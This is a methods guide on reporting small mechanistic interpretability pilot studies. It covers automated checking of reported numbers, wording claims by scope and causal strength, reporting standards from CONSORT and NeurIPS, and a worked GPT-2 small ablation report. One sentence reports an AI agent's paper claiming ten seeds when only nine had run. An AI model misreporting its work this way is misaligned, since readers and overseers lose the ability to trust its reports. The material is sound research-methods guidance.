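Their own checker also compares the words around each number. It first collects the numbers in a paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. For each one, it records the surrounding text, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then looks for saved results that round to the same value, ignoring the agent's prose and code, and scores how well the words match:

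s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

Here C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the saved result's label and file path. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical.

To rule out chance matches, the checker repeats the search with up to ten nearby decoy values. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy.

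In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38 and beat all the decoys, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported 0.1000 as an experimental result. That value appeared 24 times in the files, so a search for the value alone would have accepted it. However, the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, and the checker did not certify the number.

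The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the human labels supported 78 of those, a precision of 92% (95% interval 84% to 97%). The researchers had deliberately sampled extra certified results. After adjusting for this, they estimated that the checker certifies only 23% of all results.

The checker left 126 results uncertified, although 80 of them were traceable. It often missed a correct source because several numbers shared a sentence, which weakened the word match, or because another entry had a more similar label. A person therefore needs to check uncertified numbers, since a reader who treated "not verified" as "false" would have wrongly rejected 80 numbers and correctly rejected 46.

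The researchers also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence as the human labellers. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7 of those. The two worked best together. On results the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

The checker would work especially poorly on an interpretability pilot, where the labels for different conditions can be almost identical. Suppose a researcher reports the control head's flip rate of 0.17 as the target head's. If the paper's wording is "target head flip rate" and the saved label is "control head flip rate", they share three words out of five, and the score is 3/(√5 × √4) = 0.67. This is far above the threshold, so the checker would accept the wrong number unless a decoy scored as high.

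The checker also skips whole numbers, because most are counts, years or labels. But in a small pilot, the seed and prompt counts are among the most important numbers in the report. The benchmark's AI judge noted that one agent's paper claimed ten seeds when only nine had run, an error this checker could not have caught.

### A procedure for one researcher

A researcher working alone can prevent many of these mistakes by saving the results in one file with a row for each prompt and ablation. Each row should contain the prompt, the template, the ablated head, and the logit difference before and after ablation. A script can then produce every table and percentage from that file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting numbers from saved results instead of retyping them would remove most of the misattribution they found, though they did not test this. A script can still put a number under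 the wrong heading, so the researcher should check at least one cell in each column against the raw rows by hand.

Every run needs an identifier linked to its code version, model, settings, seed and prompt file. The researcher can then list the source of each reported number, as in this example for the pilot.

| Number in the text | Calculation | Run | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 (75%) | Flips, target head ablated | R07 | All 12 |
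| 2 of 12 (17%) | Flips, control head ablated | R08 | All 12 |
| 1.2 | Mean drop in logit difference, target head ablated | R07 | All 12 |
| p = 0.016 | Exact McNemar test, 7 discordant prompts to 0 | R07 and R08 | All 12, paired |

The last column would expose an undisclosed subset. If R07 were later rerun with different settings, the rerun should get a new identifier, so that the old results remain available and the list still points to the correct results.

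Before releasing the report, the researcher should recompute every number in the abstract from the saved rows, not the tables. They should also check that the wording next to each number correctly states what it counts and what it is a share of. Recomputing alone would have missed the problems in the abstracts of Mahale and of Bianchi and colleagues, where the numbers were real but the wording around them caused the trouble.

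Rounding needs a fixed rule, and the safest is to calculate with unrounded values and round once, at the end. If the target head had flipped 10 of 12 answers and the control head 2, the difference would be 8/12, or 67 percentage points. Subtracting the rounded percentages, 83 and 17, would give 66. Results can also differ when a value lies exactly halfway between two rounded values. Bianchi and colleagues report 207 proposed fixes for 240 mistakes, which is exactly 86.25%, and give it as 86.3%. Software that rounds halves to the nearest even digit would print 86.2%, so an automatic comparison would wrongly flag an error.

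Finally, someone else should trace a sample of the numbers back to the tables and runs. There is little evidence that this helps. Nuijten and colleagues describe an earlier study that found no clear link between various ways of sharing the analysis among co-authors and fewer errors, but none of those ways included checking each other's p-values.

The second person should check all the main results and choose the others at random, because the researcher might pick numbers that are easy to trace. For each number, they should start from the sentence in the report, find the run, recompute the value and confirm that the words describe it correctly. In a short pilot report, they should trace every number, because even 20 correct numbers sampled from a long report would be compatible with errors in up to 14% of the rest. If they can't find a number's source, the researcher should look for it before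 deciding that the number is wrong, and should leave the number out of the report if the source can't be found.

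## How claims are worded and how readers take them

A correctly traced number can still appear in a sentence that claims too much. Most research on how people read such sentences comes from psychology and medicine, and much of it concerns generics, which are present-tense statements about a whole category without a limiting word such as "some" or "most". "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" and "attention heads copy names" are both generics.

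### How people read generics

DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, suspected that researchers were giving up precision to make bolder claims. They analysed nearly 1,150 psychology articles from 2015 and 2016 and found generic language in 89% of the research summaries, according to UC Santa Cruz (2019). Callanan illustrated the problem by contrasting "what the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "what 5-year-olds do". A summary counted if it contained at least one generic, so the 89% does not measure how much of the text was generic. The team also tested readers, and DeJesus, Callanan and Gelman report in *how scientists communicate* that small differences in wording changed how important readers thought the findings were.

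Generics such as "boys play with trucks" are hard to refute. One boy who dislikes trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not the generic, as *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* explains. People also need very little evidence to accept a generic as true, according to *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025). Yet undergraduates in earlier studies took generics to cover almost every member of a category, as *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) notes. A reader could therefore accept "attention heads copy names" on evidence from a few heads, and then expect nearly all heads to do it.

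In the most detailed of these reader studies, Peters and colleagues gave 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each person saw six conclusions as generics, six in the past tense and six hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how broadly it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The team also collected 100 responses from two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the averages below include them.

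| Wording | Breadth, compared with the generic | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

The past tense made findings seem narrower without making them less credible. The 0.05 gain in credibility is too small to matter on a five-point scale, but it offers some reassurance to researchers who fear that narrow wording will put readers off. Some earlier work with laypeople found no difference in perceived breadth between the two wordings, so the effect in the first column is less certain than its size suggests.

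Hedging lowered credibility, but the ratings don't show which hedge was responsible, because the analysis combined "might" with "the study suggests". Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant effect of medium size. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% chose the past tense and only 6% chose the bare generic. In their comments, many disliked "might" because it was vague, which may help explain the lower ratings. One wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that".

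Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generics as less broad than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. Experts from other fields did not differ clearly from laypeople, although those groups were small. Peters and colleagues conclude that the difference came from knowledge of the field, not from advanced education in general. None of these studies tested readers of interpretability research. If the pattern carries over, a specialist will read "the model uses this head to copy names" as shorthand for an ablation result, while a policymaker or a chemist will take it literally.

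Language models may widen claims further. Both models rated the generics as broader than laypeople did, and changing to the past tense lowered the models' ratings less than laypeople's, if at all. Peters and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models summarising scientific texts often replaced qualified claims with generics. If a researcher limits a claim only through its tense, a summary may lose that limit.

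### What each kind of claim needs

An existence claim is a claim that something happens at least once, so one sound case is enough to support it. In the invented 12-prompt pilot, a single flipped answer shows that ablating the target head can change this model's choice of name. An interval or second seed would not strengthen that claim. The researcher still has to check that the case is sound, for example by confirming that the code ablated the intended head and that the name was scored correctly.

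When Wang and colleagues ablated the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over and the logit difference barely fell. This one result refutes the claim that ablating important components always does serious damage, but not the generic claim "ablating important components does serious damage", which allows exceptions. Researchers who want a general claim to be testable should therefore write "all", "most" or a percentage.

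Broader claims need more evidence. A result for a fixed set of prompts needs only a correct and complete count. A rate for a population of prompts needs a definition of that population, a sample from it and an interval that accounts for prompts that share a template. A claim about the model covers every ordinary way of posing the task, so the researcher has to vary the wording and the type of ablation. If the claim concerns an SAE feature, the researcher also has to train more than one SAE.

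Claims about models in general need several training seeds and model families. They also need a rule for recognising the same mechanism in another model, which Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* asks researchers to state before testing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns against treating a mechanism in a model as a mechanism in the outside world. A circuit for verb agreement, for instance, might suggest a hypothesis about how people process grammar, but only experiments on people could confirm it.

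### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

How widely a claim applies is separate from whether it is causal. Joshi and colleagues sort causal claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. They illustrate it with refusal, in which a model declines to answer a harmful request.

The weakest evidence is an association, where a researcher observes that activity at some layer predicts whether the model will refuse. This supports "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "this layer computes refusal", because the model may never use the decoded information. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention, where the researcher changes the activity and the refusal rate changes. This supports "intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions" but not "this is the refusal mechanism", because changing other parts of the model might have the same effect.

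The top rung is for counterfactual claims about a single case, such as a claim that a certain change in the model's activity would have made it refuse a harmful prompt that it had complied with. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really interventional, because patching comes with no model of what should stay fixed while the activity changes.

This seems too strict for the narrowest claims. A researcher can run one prompt through a fixed network twice, once intact and once with a head ablated, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both treatments at the same moment. If the forward pass has no random step, "with this head ablated, the model would have answered 'John' to this prompt" is a measurement. The objection is much stronger when the claim concerns a concept, as in "if the model had not noticed the repeated name", because nobody knows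 that the ablation removed that and nothing else. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question under what conditions patching and counterfactual reasoning give the same answer.

The table below combines scope with the two lower rungs. It uses the pilot's follow-up test, for which the researcher wrote 12 new prompts from 12 new templates. Ablating the target head flipped the answer on seven of them. Suppose the researcher also found that the head attended mostly to the right name on ten.

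| Scope | What the claim needs | Wording after observation | Wording after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one case | One case, checked for errors | "This head sometimes attends mostly to the right name." | "Ablating this head can flip the model's answer." |
| These prompts | A complete count | "The head attended mostly to the right name on 10 of 12 prompts." | "Ablating the head flipped 7 of 12 answers." |
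| A population of prompts | A defined population, a sample and an interval | "We estimate that it does so on 83% of such prompts (55% to 95%)." | "We estimate that ablation flips 58% of such answers (32% to 81%)." |
| The model | Varied wording and several types of ablation | "In this model, the head's attention is associated with the name chosen." | "In this model, the choice of name depends partly on this head." |
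| Models in general | Several training seeds and families, with a matching rule fixed in advance | "In the families we tested, heads of this kind attend to the right name." | "In the families we tested, ablating heads of this kind changes the choice of name." |

The follow-up test supports the sentences in the first two rows. It supports those in the third only if the 12 templates are a reasonable sample of the population, and it cannot support those in the last two.

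### How often the wording goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often interpretability papers use language from a higher rung than their methods support. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and rated the method and the wording of each. They classed probing as association, and ablation and patching as intervention. For wording, they assigned "predicts" and "is decodable from" to the lowest rung, "causally affects" and "mediates" to the middle rung, and terms including "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit" to the top rung.

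In 53.5% of the claims (95% interval about 44% to 63%), the wording was on a higher rung than the method. Most of these were one rung too high, usually because a paper described a patching result as a complete mechanism. In 12.4% of all claims the wording was two rungs too high, for example when a paper reported a probe's success as "the model encodes X". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the pattern.

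The uncertainty in the 53.5% figure is much wider than its interval. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and rated the claims, and people checked only part of its work. When seven language models rated the same claims with identical instructions, the share with elevated wording ranged from 34% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 42%. Krippendorff's alpha for the wording ratings was 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, below the team's target of 0.6. "Between a third and two thirds" would be a fairer summary than "roughly half".

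The result also depends on what "encodes" means. The rating instructions put the word on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. By the checklist's standard, a successful probe is enough to justify "encodes". Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers often use the word loosely, and they ask readers not to treat the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. A researcher can avoid the dispute by writing "a probe can predict X from layer 8", which both standards allow.

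Joshi and colleagues rated "may encode" the same as "encodes", reasoning that someone skimming the abstract will come away with the same causal story. This is harsh on careful writers, but hedging does have a real limit. "The head may compute the indirect object" expresses less confidence than "The head computes the indirect object", but it proposes the same mechanism, and an ablation result alone does not test that mechanism.

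### Scope statements

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, proposes a standard way to state a claim's limits. The framework's pages name no author, so its proposals have only their arguments to recommend them. In Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty*, every conclusion comes with a scope statement that has four parts:

- the model and its size
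- the task and where the prompts came from
- the type of ablation and the numbers of prompts, seeds and checkpoints
- what the researcher did not test

The framework's example concerns subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. It specifies 200 held-out prompts, "3 seeds" and zero ablation at one named point in layer 8, then lists other models, other families of prompts and one control as untested. But "3 seeds" could refer to draws of prompts or to random controls, and it can't refer to training seeds if the experiment used only the released GPT-2 small. The example also omits the number of templates. A pilot report should state what the seeds varied and how many templates were used.

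The same page lists five common overclaims. The last column below suggests a narrower wording for each.

| What the researcher showed | Overclaim | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|
| A finding in GPT-2 small | "Transformers implement X" | "GPT-2 small shows X on this task" |
| A finding on 15 IOI templates | "The IOI mechanism" | "A mechanism consistent with our results on 15 IOI templates" |
| An effect at one intervention strength | "Causal manipulation of X" | "Adding the vector at strength 4 changed X" |
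| A finding at the final checkpoint | "GPT-2 small's mechanism" | "A mechanism in the fully trained GPT-2 small" |
| A finding with one random seed | "The model's circuit" | "The circuit that our search found with seed 0" |

The last two entries matter only for some claims. Most people who write "GPT-2 small" mean the finished model, so the checkpoint matters only if the claim is about how the mechanism developed. A claim about one released model does not require testing models trained from other seeds.

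*FlyHack* (2026) reaches a similar list by experimentally testing claims about flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow a map of real neurons. The size of the effects depended on the type of intervention, and the circuits varied with how the researcher represented them and between trained copies of the model. The paper concludes that a claim should name the model family, the intervention, the circuit representation and the trained copy. Lin and Liu would add the assumptions behind any causal claim, and how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

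A scope statement does not fix a wrong description of what a component does. Mechanistic Validity separates a component's identity from its role. The claim "Head 9.9 is in the circuit" needs only evidence that ablating the head changes the output. Calling the head a "name-mover" also describes its job, which calls for evidence from its weights and a check that it doesn't do the same thing on unrelated inputs. Papers often move from the first kind of claim to the second simply by naming the head. A pilot can still use a descriptive name if it calls the role a hypothesis.

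Advice on the word "necessary" conflicts. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* accepts "causally necessary for IOI" as a description of an ablation result, whereas Joshi and colleagues list inferring "necessary" from ablation as a typical overclaim. The original pilot supports Joshi and colleagues. Ablating the target head left 3 of the 12 answers unchanged, so the head was not necessary on those prompts. "Ablating the head flipped 9 of 12 answers" reports the result without claiming necessity.

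Mechanistic Validity also recommends a coverage ratio, the number of cases in which a claim holds divided by the number tested. For the pilot, that is 9/12, or 75%. The ratio is useful next to phrases such as "main role", if readers don't confuse a share of cases with a share of an effect. For example, Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the average logit difference, which does not mean it worked on 87% of the prompts.

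### Six sentences rewritten

The overclaims below are invented. The rewritten versions use numbers from the 12-prompt pilot where possible, assuming its model was GPT-2 small. The numbers for the SAE feature come from Moghadasi and Ghaderi, and those for the circuit, the five draws and head B are invented.

| Overclaim | Rewritten |
|---|---|
| "We found the circuit for indirect object identification." | "EAP-IG found a 20-edge circuit that kept 85% of the mean logit difference on our 120 prompts. We tried no other search method." |
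| "The model uses this head to identify the indirect object." | "Ablating this head flipped 9 of 12 answers, and ablating a control head flipped 2. The head may copy the name, but we did not test this." |
| "The effect is robust across five seeds." | "In five draws of prompts from the same three templates, the mean drop in logit difference ranged from 0.9 to 1.4. We tested one trained model." |
| "This SAE feature causes the model's failures." | "The feature was more active when the model failed. Ablating it did not help: the model got 3 of 45 prompts right before and 2 after." |
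| "Ablating head B has no effect." | "Ablating head B flipped none of 12 answers, which is compatible with a flip rate of up to 22%. We did not look for backup heads." |
| Title: "How Language Models Decide Who Receives a Gift" | Title: "Ablating One Attention Head in GPT-2 Small Flipped 9 of 12 Name Choices: A Pilot Study" |

The phrase "the circuit" is a problem because it implies that no other circuit would do. "The" is harmless when it refers back to a circuit already described, but the first mention, and above all the abstract, should say "a circuit" and name the method that found it. Mechanistic Validity would let researchers make a stronger claim after they apply a second method with different assumptions and report how far the two circuits overlap.

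The word "robust" leaves out what the researcher varied and how much the result changed, and it adds nothing once a report gives both. "Causes" is sometimes exactly right. Ablating the target head did cause nine answers to flip, so the word is accurate there. It is wrong in the sentence about the SAE feature, because ablating the feature did not reduce the failures.

"No effect" usually means that the researcher did not detect one. A negative result is more useful if the researcher first decides what size of effect would matter. If the researcher had said in advance that flip rates below 25% would not matter, the upper bound of 22% would barely support "any effect is too small to matter here", provided that the 12 prompts are independent. The drop in logit difference belongs in the same sentence, because the logit difference can fall considerably without the answer flipping.

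Titles need the most care because many people read nothing else. A title can be narrow without being clumsy. For example, the subtitle of Wang and colleagues' paper refers to "a circuit" and names both the task and the model, GPT-2 small.

None of the rewritten sentences needs the past tense. Evidence from psychology favours the past tense, but some participants in Peters and colleagues' study complained that "was effective" could mean that a treatment no longer works. In a fixed model, "ablating this head flips nine of these 12 answers" is as accurate as "flipped", because anyone who repeats the run should get the same result. The count and the word "these" limit the claim in either tense.

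### When caution hides a finding

Researchers can also claim too little. If every sentence in a report contains "may" or "preliminary", readers cannot tell a measured result from a guess, and they may ignore a finding that deserves a follow-up. Overhedging is most harmful for existence claims, because one case is enough to prove them. The backup-head result in GPT-2 small shows that ablation can understate a component's importance, and the researcher should say so plainly instead of writing "Our results may suggest that ablation can sometimes understate a component's importance."

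Vague hedges can also make readers trust a claim less. In the study by Peters and colleagues, participants found hedged conclusions the least credible of the three wordings. They preferred "the study suggests", but some worried that it could make a solid effect sound smaller or statistically doubtful.

Being precise about scope is more useful than hedging. "This head may play a role in choosing names" would be hard to prove wrong whatever the experiment found. "Ablating this head flipped 9 of 12 answers, and ablating a control head flipped 2" contains no hedge, yet it claims less about the head's function, gives the reader much more information, and could have turned out false. Joshi and colleagues argue similarly for their checklist that a paper with clear limits, even if its claims are narrower, contributes more than one whose language implies stronger evidence. This is a judgement about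 what helps the field, and they did not test it on readers.

Stating scope precisely also has drawbacks. Readers from outside the field may not know whether 12 prompts from three templates are a lot or a little, and a long list of untested conditions can make the result hard to find. Some participants in Peters and colleagues' study also warned that the past tense makes a finding seem to apply only to the people studied.

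A researcher can address this by adding one sentence of interpretation after the measurement. For the original 12 prompts, it might read, "We expect similar results with other names in these three templates, but we don't know whether the effect extends to other sentence patterns." The researcher then states the one thing they don't know and can report the count of flipped answers without a "may".

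## Published guidance and a complete worked report

A researcher writing up a small interpretability pilot can borrow from a detailed medical standard for reporting pilot trials, and from the checklists and reviewing rules that machine learning conferences apply to papers of any size. Neither source quite fits a study of one model and a dozen prompts, but much of both is useful.

### The medical standard for pilot trials

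CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) adapted it in *CONSORT 2010 statement* for pilot trials, which test all or part of a planned larger trial on a smaller scale. They had 93 specialists rate each item, then revised the list at a two-day meeting of experts.

A medical pilot mainly tests feasibility, such as whether enough patients will join and stay to the end. Eldridge and colleagues advise against making a test of the treatment's effectiveness an objective, because pilots usually have too few participants to test it. They ask authors to list specific questions instead. In one trial of lifestyle advice for heart patients, the protocol had seven quantitative objectives, but the published report replaced them with a few general aims. A full list in the report helps readers judge which objectives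 the pilot met.

Feasibility is rarely the main uncertainty in interpretability, since prompts don't drop out of a study. Researchers can use a pilot to check whether the model performs the task, how many prompts an exclusion rule removes and how much an effect varies between prompts. But they usually also want to know whether there is an effect. A reasonable adaptation is to describe the effect in the pilot and test the hypothesis later on new prompts.

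Authors should also explain their sample size. Eldridge and colleagues suggest basing it on the precision needed. They quote a trial whose researchers aimed for 120 participants because they felt this would be enough. In the invented 12-prompt pilot, the 95% interval for the flip rate is 44 percentage points wide. About 70 independent prompts would narrow it to 20 points. The sample sizes that medical statisticians recommend, such as 15 patients per group for a medium-sized effect, do not transfer to ablation studies because they apply to separate groups of patients. An ablation study usually tests both heads on the same prompts, and the number of templates may matter more than the number of prompts.

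The most useful item for interpretability covers the criteria for proceeding to the larger study, which researchers should set before they see the results. In one pilot of a training programme for family doctors, the criterion was that at least half of the clinics contacted would take part, but only five of 21 did. The researchers took this as a reason to change the protocol, not as proof that the trial was impossible. The shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% Wilson interval for five out of 21 runs from 11% to 45%.

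In smaller pilots, chance can easily push a result across a threshold. Eldridge and colleagues therefore describe a traffic-light system with two thresholds. Researchers stop if the result is below the lower one, proceed if it is above the upper one, and consider changes if it falls in between.

| What the medical standard covers | Does it transfer? | Equivalent in an interpretability pilot |
|---|---|---|
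| "Pilot" or "feasibility" in the title | Yes | The same word, with the name of the model |
| Specific objectives and no test of effectiveness | Partly | Describe the effect now and test it on new prompts |
| Reason for the sample size | Yes | Reasons for the numbers of prompts, templates and seeds |
| Criteria for proceeding | Yes | A result on new templates that would start or stop a larger study |
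| Changes to the methods, with reasons | Yes | For example, a new type of corrupted prompt halfway through |
| Number of participants at each stage | Yes | Prompts written, excluded and analysed, for each template |
| Estimates with 95% intervals and no p-values | Mostly | Keep p-values for tests planned in advance |
| Randomisation and blinding | Rarely | Random control heads, or raters who don't know which condition they are rating |
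| Consent, ethical approval and harm to participants | Rarely | Needed only if people take part, for example as raters |

The standard formally covers only randomised pilots, but Eldridge and colleagues expect that researchers can adapt much of it to other pilots. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* also warns that some researchers call a study a pilot only because it is small, with no clear intention of running a larger one. An interpretability report that calls its study a pilot should therefore describe the intended larger study.

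### What machine learning conferences ask for

The *Main Track Handbook* for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires every author to complete a paper checklist (NeurIPS, 2026). The checklist is meant to make authors think about reproducibility, transparency and ethics, and it does not count towards the nine-page limit.

The NeurIPS checklist's guidance on error bars grew from a single question in 2021 to a long paragraph in 2024 (Recht, 2025, *Standard error of what now*). By then, NeurIPS wanted authors to state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated the bar and what they assumed. Authors also had to say whether the bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error, and avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values.

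All of this guidance applies to pilot studies in mechanistic interpretability. Naming the source of variation matters most, because "five seeds" is ambiguous. The warning about impossible values is another reason to use Wilson intervals in a small pilot.

Authors may answer "no" to a checklist question if they justify the answer. The *Paper information checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS instructions, gives the example of error bars that would take too much computation, as does an earlier edition of those instructions (NeurIPS, 2022). A researcher studying GPT-2 small could fairly give this reason for not retraining the model, but not for leaving out an interval for the 12 prompts, which takes a minute to calculate.

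NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. In the handbook, NeurIPS asks that the code ideally run as submitted, and that authors explain any obstacle to this, such as specialised hardware or software that is not free. A pilot on GPT-2 small will rarely need either.

A small pilot is unlikely to meet NeurIPS's standard for a full paper. NeurIPS has a category called "Concept & Feasibility", which the handbook describes as high-risk, high-reward ideas with preliminary results. But the *Reviewing Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2026) still require strong support for every claim in these papers, and contrast them with workshop papers, whose ideas may be only partly supported. NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but the result must be surprising and come with a deeper analysis. Showing that a finding about an attention head failed to replicate on new templates would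 probably not be enough.

Workshops are a more natural place for pilots. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS accepted papers of four or nine pages and took a broad view of what advances the field. It also told authors that reviewers would assess reproducibility, and recommended sharing code anonymously. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2026), at a different conference, welcomed work at any stage because it does not formally publish its papers. Researchers can present unfinished results at such a workshop, but their claims still have to match the evidence.

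### How strict the rules should be

Lan and colleagues want the interpretability field to develop its own guidelines. They propose an online platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms, then debate each proposed guideline using that evidence. The guidelines should set only minimum requirements and remain open to revision.

They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they illustrate this with an invented audit. A hospital wants to use a model that flags possible heart attacks, and a study claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors find no problems with the seeds, prompts or baselines, and they reproduce the main plots. Then they notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components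 that had looked important have almost no effect, or a negative one.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose that patching a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.3 to 0.4 and the probability of "non-urgent" by the same amount, while other words become less likely. The first measure rises by ten percentage points, but the model is no closer to choosing "urgent" over "non-urgent". An author could tick a box for "we defined our metric" and still have chosen a metric that does not fit the claim.

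Lan and colleagues answer several objections to standards. They respond to the worry that rules stifle creativity by saying that the community should remove any rule it finds arbitrary. They argue against waiting for the field to mature, because early drafts will expose disagreements and delay will leave a larger and messier literature to organise. They also expect general approaches such as activation patching and steering to last, in reply to the objection that methods change too quickly.

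The last reply is only partly convincing, because the details of these approaches change. Researchers have already proposed replacements for several ways of scoring a circuit's edges. A rule that prescribed one of those methods would soon be out of date, which could be avoided by requiring authors to name their method instead. Some of Lan and colleagues' example guidelines are also far from minimal. One would require researchers to guarantee that an interpretation still holds when the data change, which almost no pilot could do.

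Recht thinks conference rules already go too far. By his count, the NeurIPS checklist has doubled in length to 3,800 words and tripled its number of items. He argues that nobody has shown that its statistical rules improve papers, and that the main advances of the past 15 years came from researchers' intuitions. For a test with only 15 questions, he recommends reading the answers instead of calculating error bars, because it is interesting if a machine can solve even one hard problem.

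This is a good argument for existence claims. It is weaker when a researcher wants to know how often an effect occurs on untried prompts. Reading all 12 answers would not establish that frequency, although every small pilot should print all its answers.

Eldridge and colleagues cite several studies which found that adopting the CONSORT checklist improved the reporting of medical trials. But better reporting does not necessarily make conclusions more reliable, so part of Recht's challenge remains unanswered.

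*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues for 95% intervals in plots of AI test results, where most developers who show error bars use one standard error. NeurIPS allowed either in its 2024 guidance, as long as authors said which they used. In the 12-prompt pilot, an error bar of one standard error would run from 62.5% to 87.5%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 47% to 91%. Readers who mistook the shorter bar for a 95% interval would think the estimate was much more precise than it is.

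The two camps agree more about disclosure than about statistics. In *Metascience of pull requests*, Recht (2025) supports one mandate, for stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. He also agrees with a writer who values preregistration but would not require it. For a pilot, this suggests requiring authors to disclose what they did but letting them choose the analysis. Disclosing 12 prompts and two ablations takes little time and does not prevent exploration.

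### The 12-prompt pilot as a complete report

A full report also has to explain how the researcher found the target head. Suppose they ablated each of the 12 heads in layer 8 on the four prompts from template A, then chose the head that flipped the most answers. The results for template A are therefore biased in that head's favour. Since the results are invented, T and K stand in for the numbers of the target and control heads.

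> *Ablating One Attention Head in GPT-2 Small Flipped 9 of 12 Name Choices: A Pilot Study*
>
> We tested whether one attention head in GPT-2 small affects which name the model chooses in 12 handwritten prompts about giving something to someone. Ablating the head flipped 9 of the 12 answers, and ablating a control head from the same layer flipped 2. We had chosen the head using four of these prompts; on the other eight, the counts were 5 and 1. The pilot covers one trained model and three sentence patterns, and we will begin a larger study only if the head passes a test on 12 new patterns.

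The disclosure box comes next, so that readers see the limits of the study before its detailed results.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Question | Does any head in layer 8 affect the choice of name enough to deserve a larger test? |
| Model | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters. The run log gives the exact revision of the weights. |
| Training seeds | One. We used the released model and did not test any retrained copy. |
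| Sampling seeds | None. We wrote the prompts by hand, and the forward pass has no random step. |
| Seeds for random controls | One. Seed 0 selected head K from the other 11 heads in layer 8. |
| Number of prompts | 12, which was as many as we could write and check in a day. We did not calculate a sample size. |
| Template A | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
| Template B | "John and Mary met at the station, and John handed a ticket to" |
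| Template C | "After the meeting with John and Mary, which ran late, John sent a report to" |
| Exclusions | None. The intact model chose the right name on all 12 prompts, with a mean logit difference of only 0.6. |
| Choice of head | We ablated all 12 heads in layer 8 on the four prompts from template A and chose head T because it flipped the most answers. |
| Ablation | Mean ablation at every token position. We averaged over 100 similar sentences with three unrelated names. |
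| Measures | The number of answers that flipped to the wrong name, and the drop in logit difference |
| Analyses tried | Two. We planned to use mean ablation. We also tried zero ablation, which flipped 10 answers for head T and 5 for head K. |
| Data and code | Both are public, with the results for every prompt and head. |

Two entries in the box affect how to interpret the result. The mean logit difference of 0.6 is far below the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their sentences, so these prompts were unusually easy to flip. Zero ablation of the control head flipped five answers instead of two, so the contrast between the heads depends partly on the type of ablation.

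| Template | Prompts | Flips, head T ablated | Flips, head K ablated | Mean drop in logit difference, head T | Mean drop in logit difference, head K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (we chose head T on these prompts) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The rest of the report fits in three short paragraphs.

> *Uncertainty.* On templates B and C, ablating head T flipped 5 of 8 answers, or 63% (95% Wilson interval 31% to 86%). This interval treats the eight prompts as independent, so it is probably too narrow. If we treat each of the three templates as one observation, the interval for the mean drop in logit difference is −1.4 to 3.8. This mean includes template A, which probably makes it too high. We do not know how the effect varies between training seeds.
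>
> *Scope.* These results cover GPT-2 small, mean ablation of one head, and 12 prompts from three templates on which the model only narrowly preferred the right name. We did not test other models, tasks or training seeds, and we did not look for backup heads. The head may copy the right name to the output, but we did not test this.
>
> *Next step.* We will write 12 new prompts from 12 new templates and ablate the same two heads. We will count the prompts that flip only when we ablate head T, then subtract the number that flip only when we ablate head K. If the difference is 6 or more, we will begin a larger study. If it is 2 or less, we will stop. If it is between 3 and 5, we will repeat the test once with 12 more templates.

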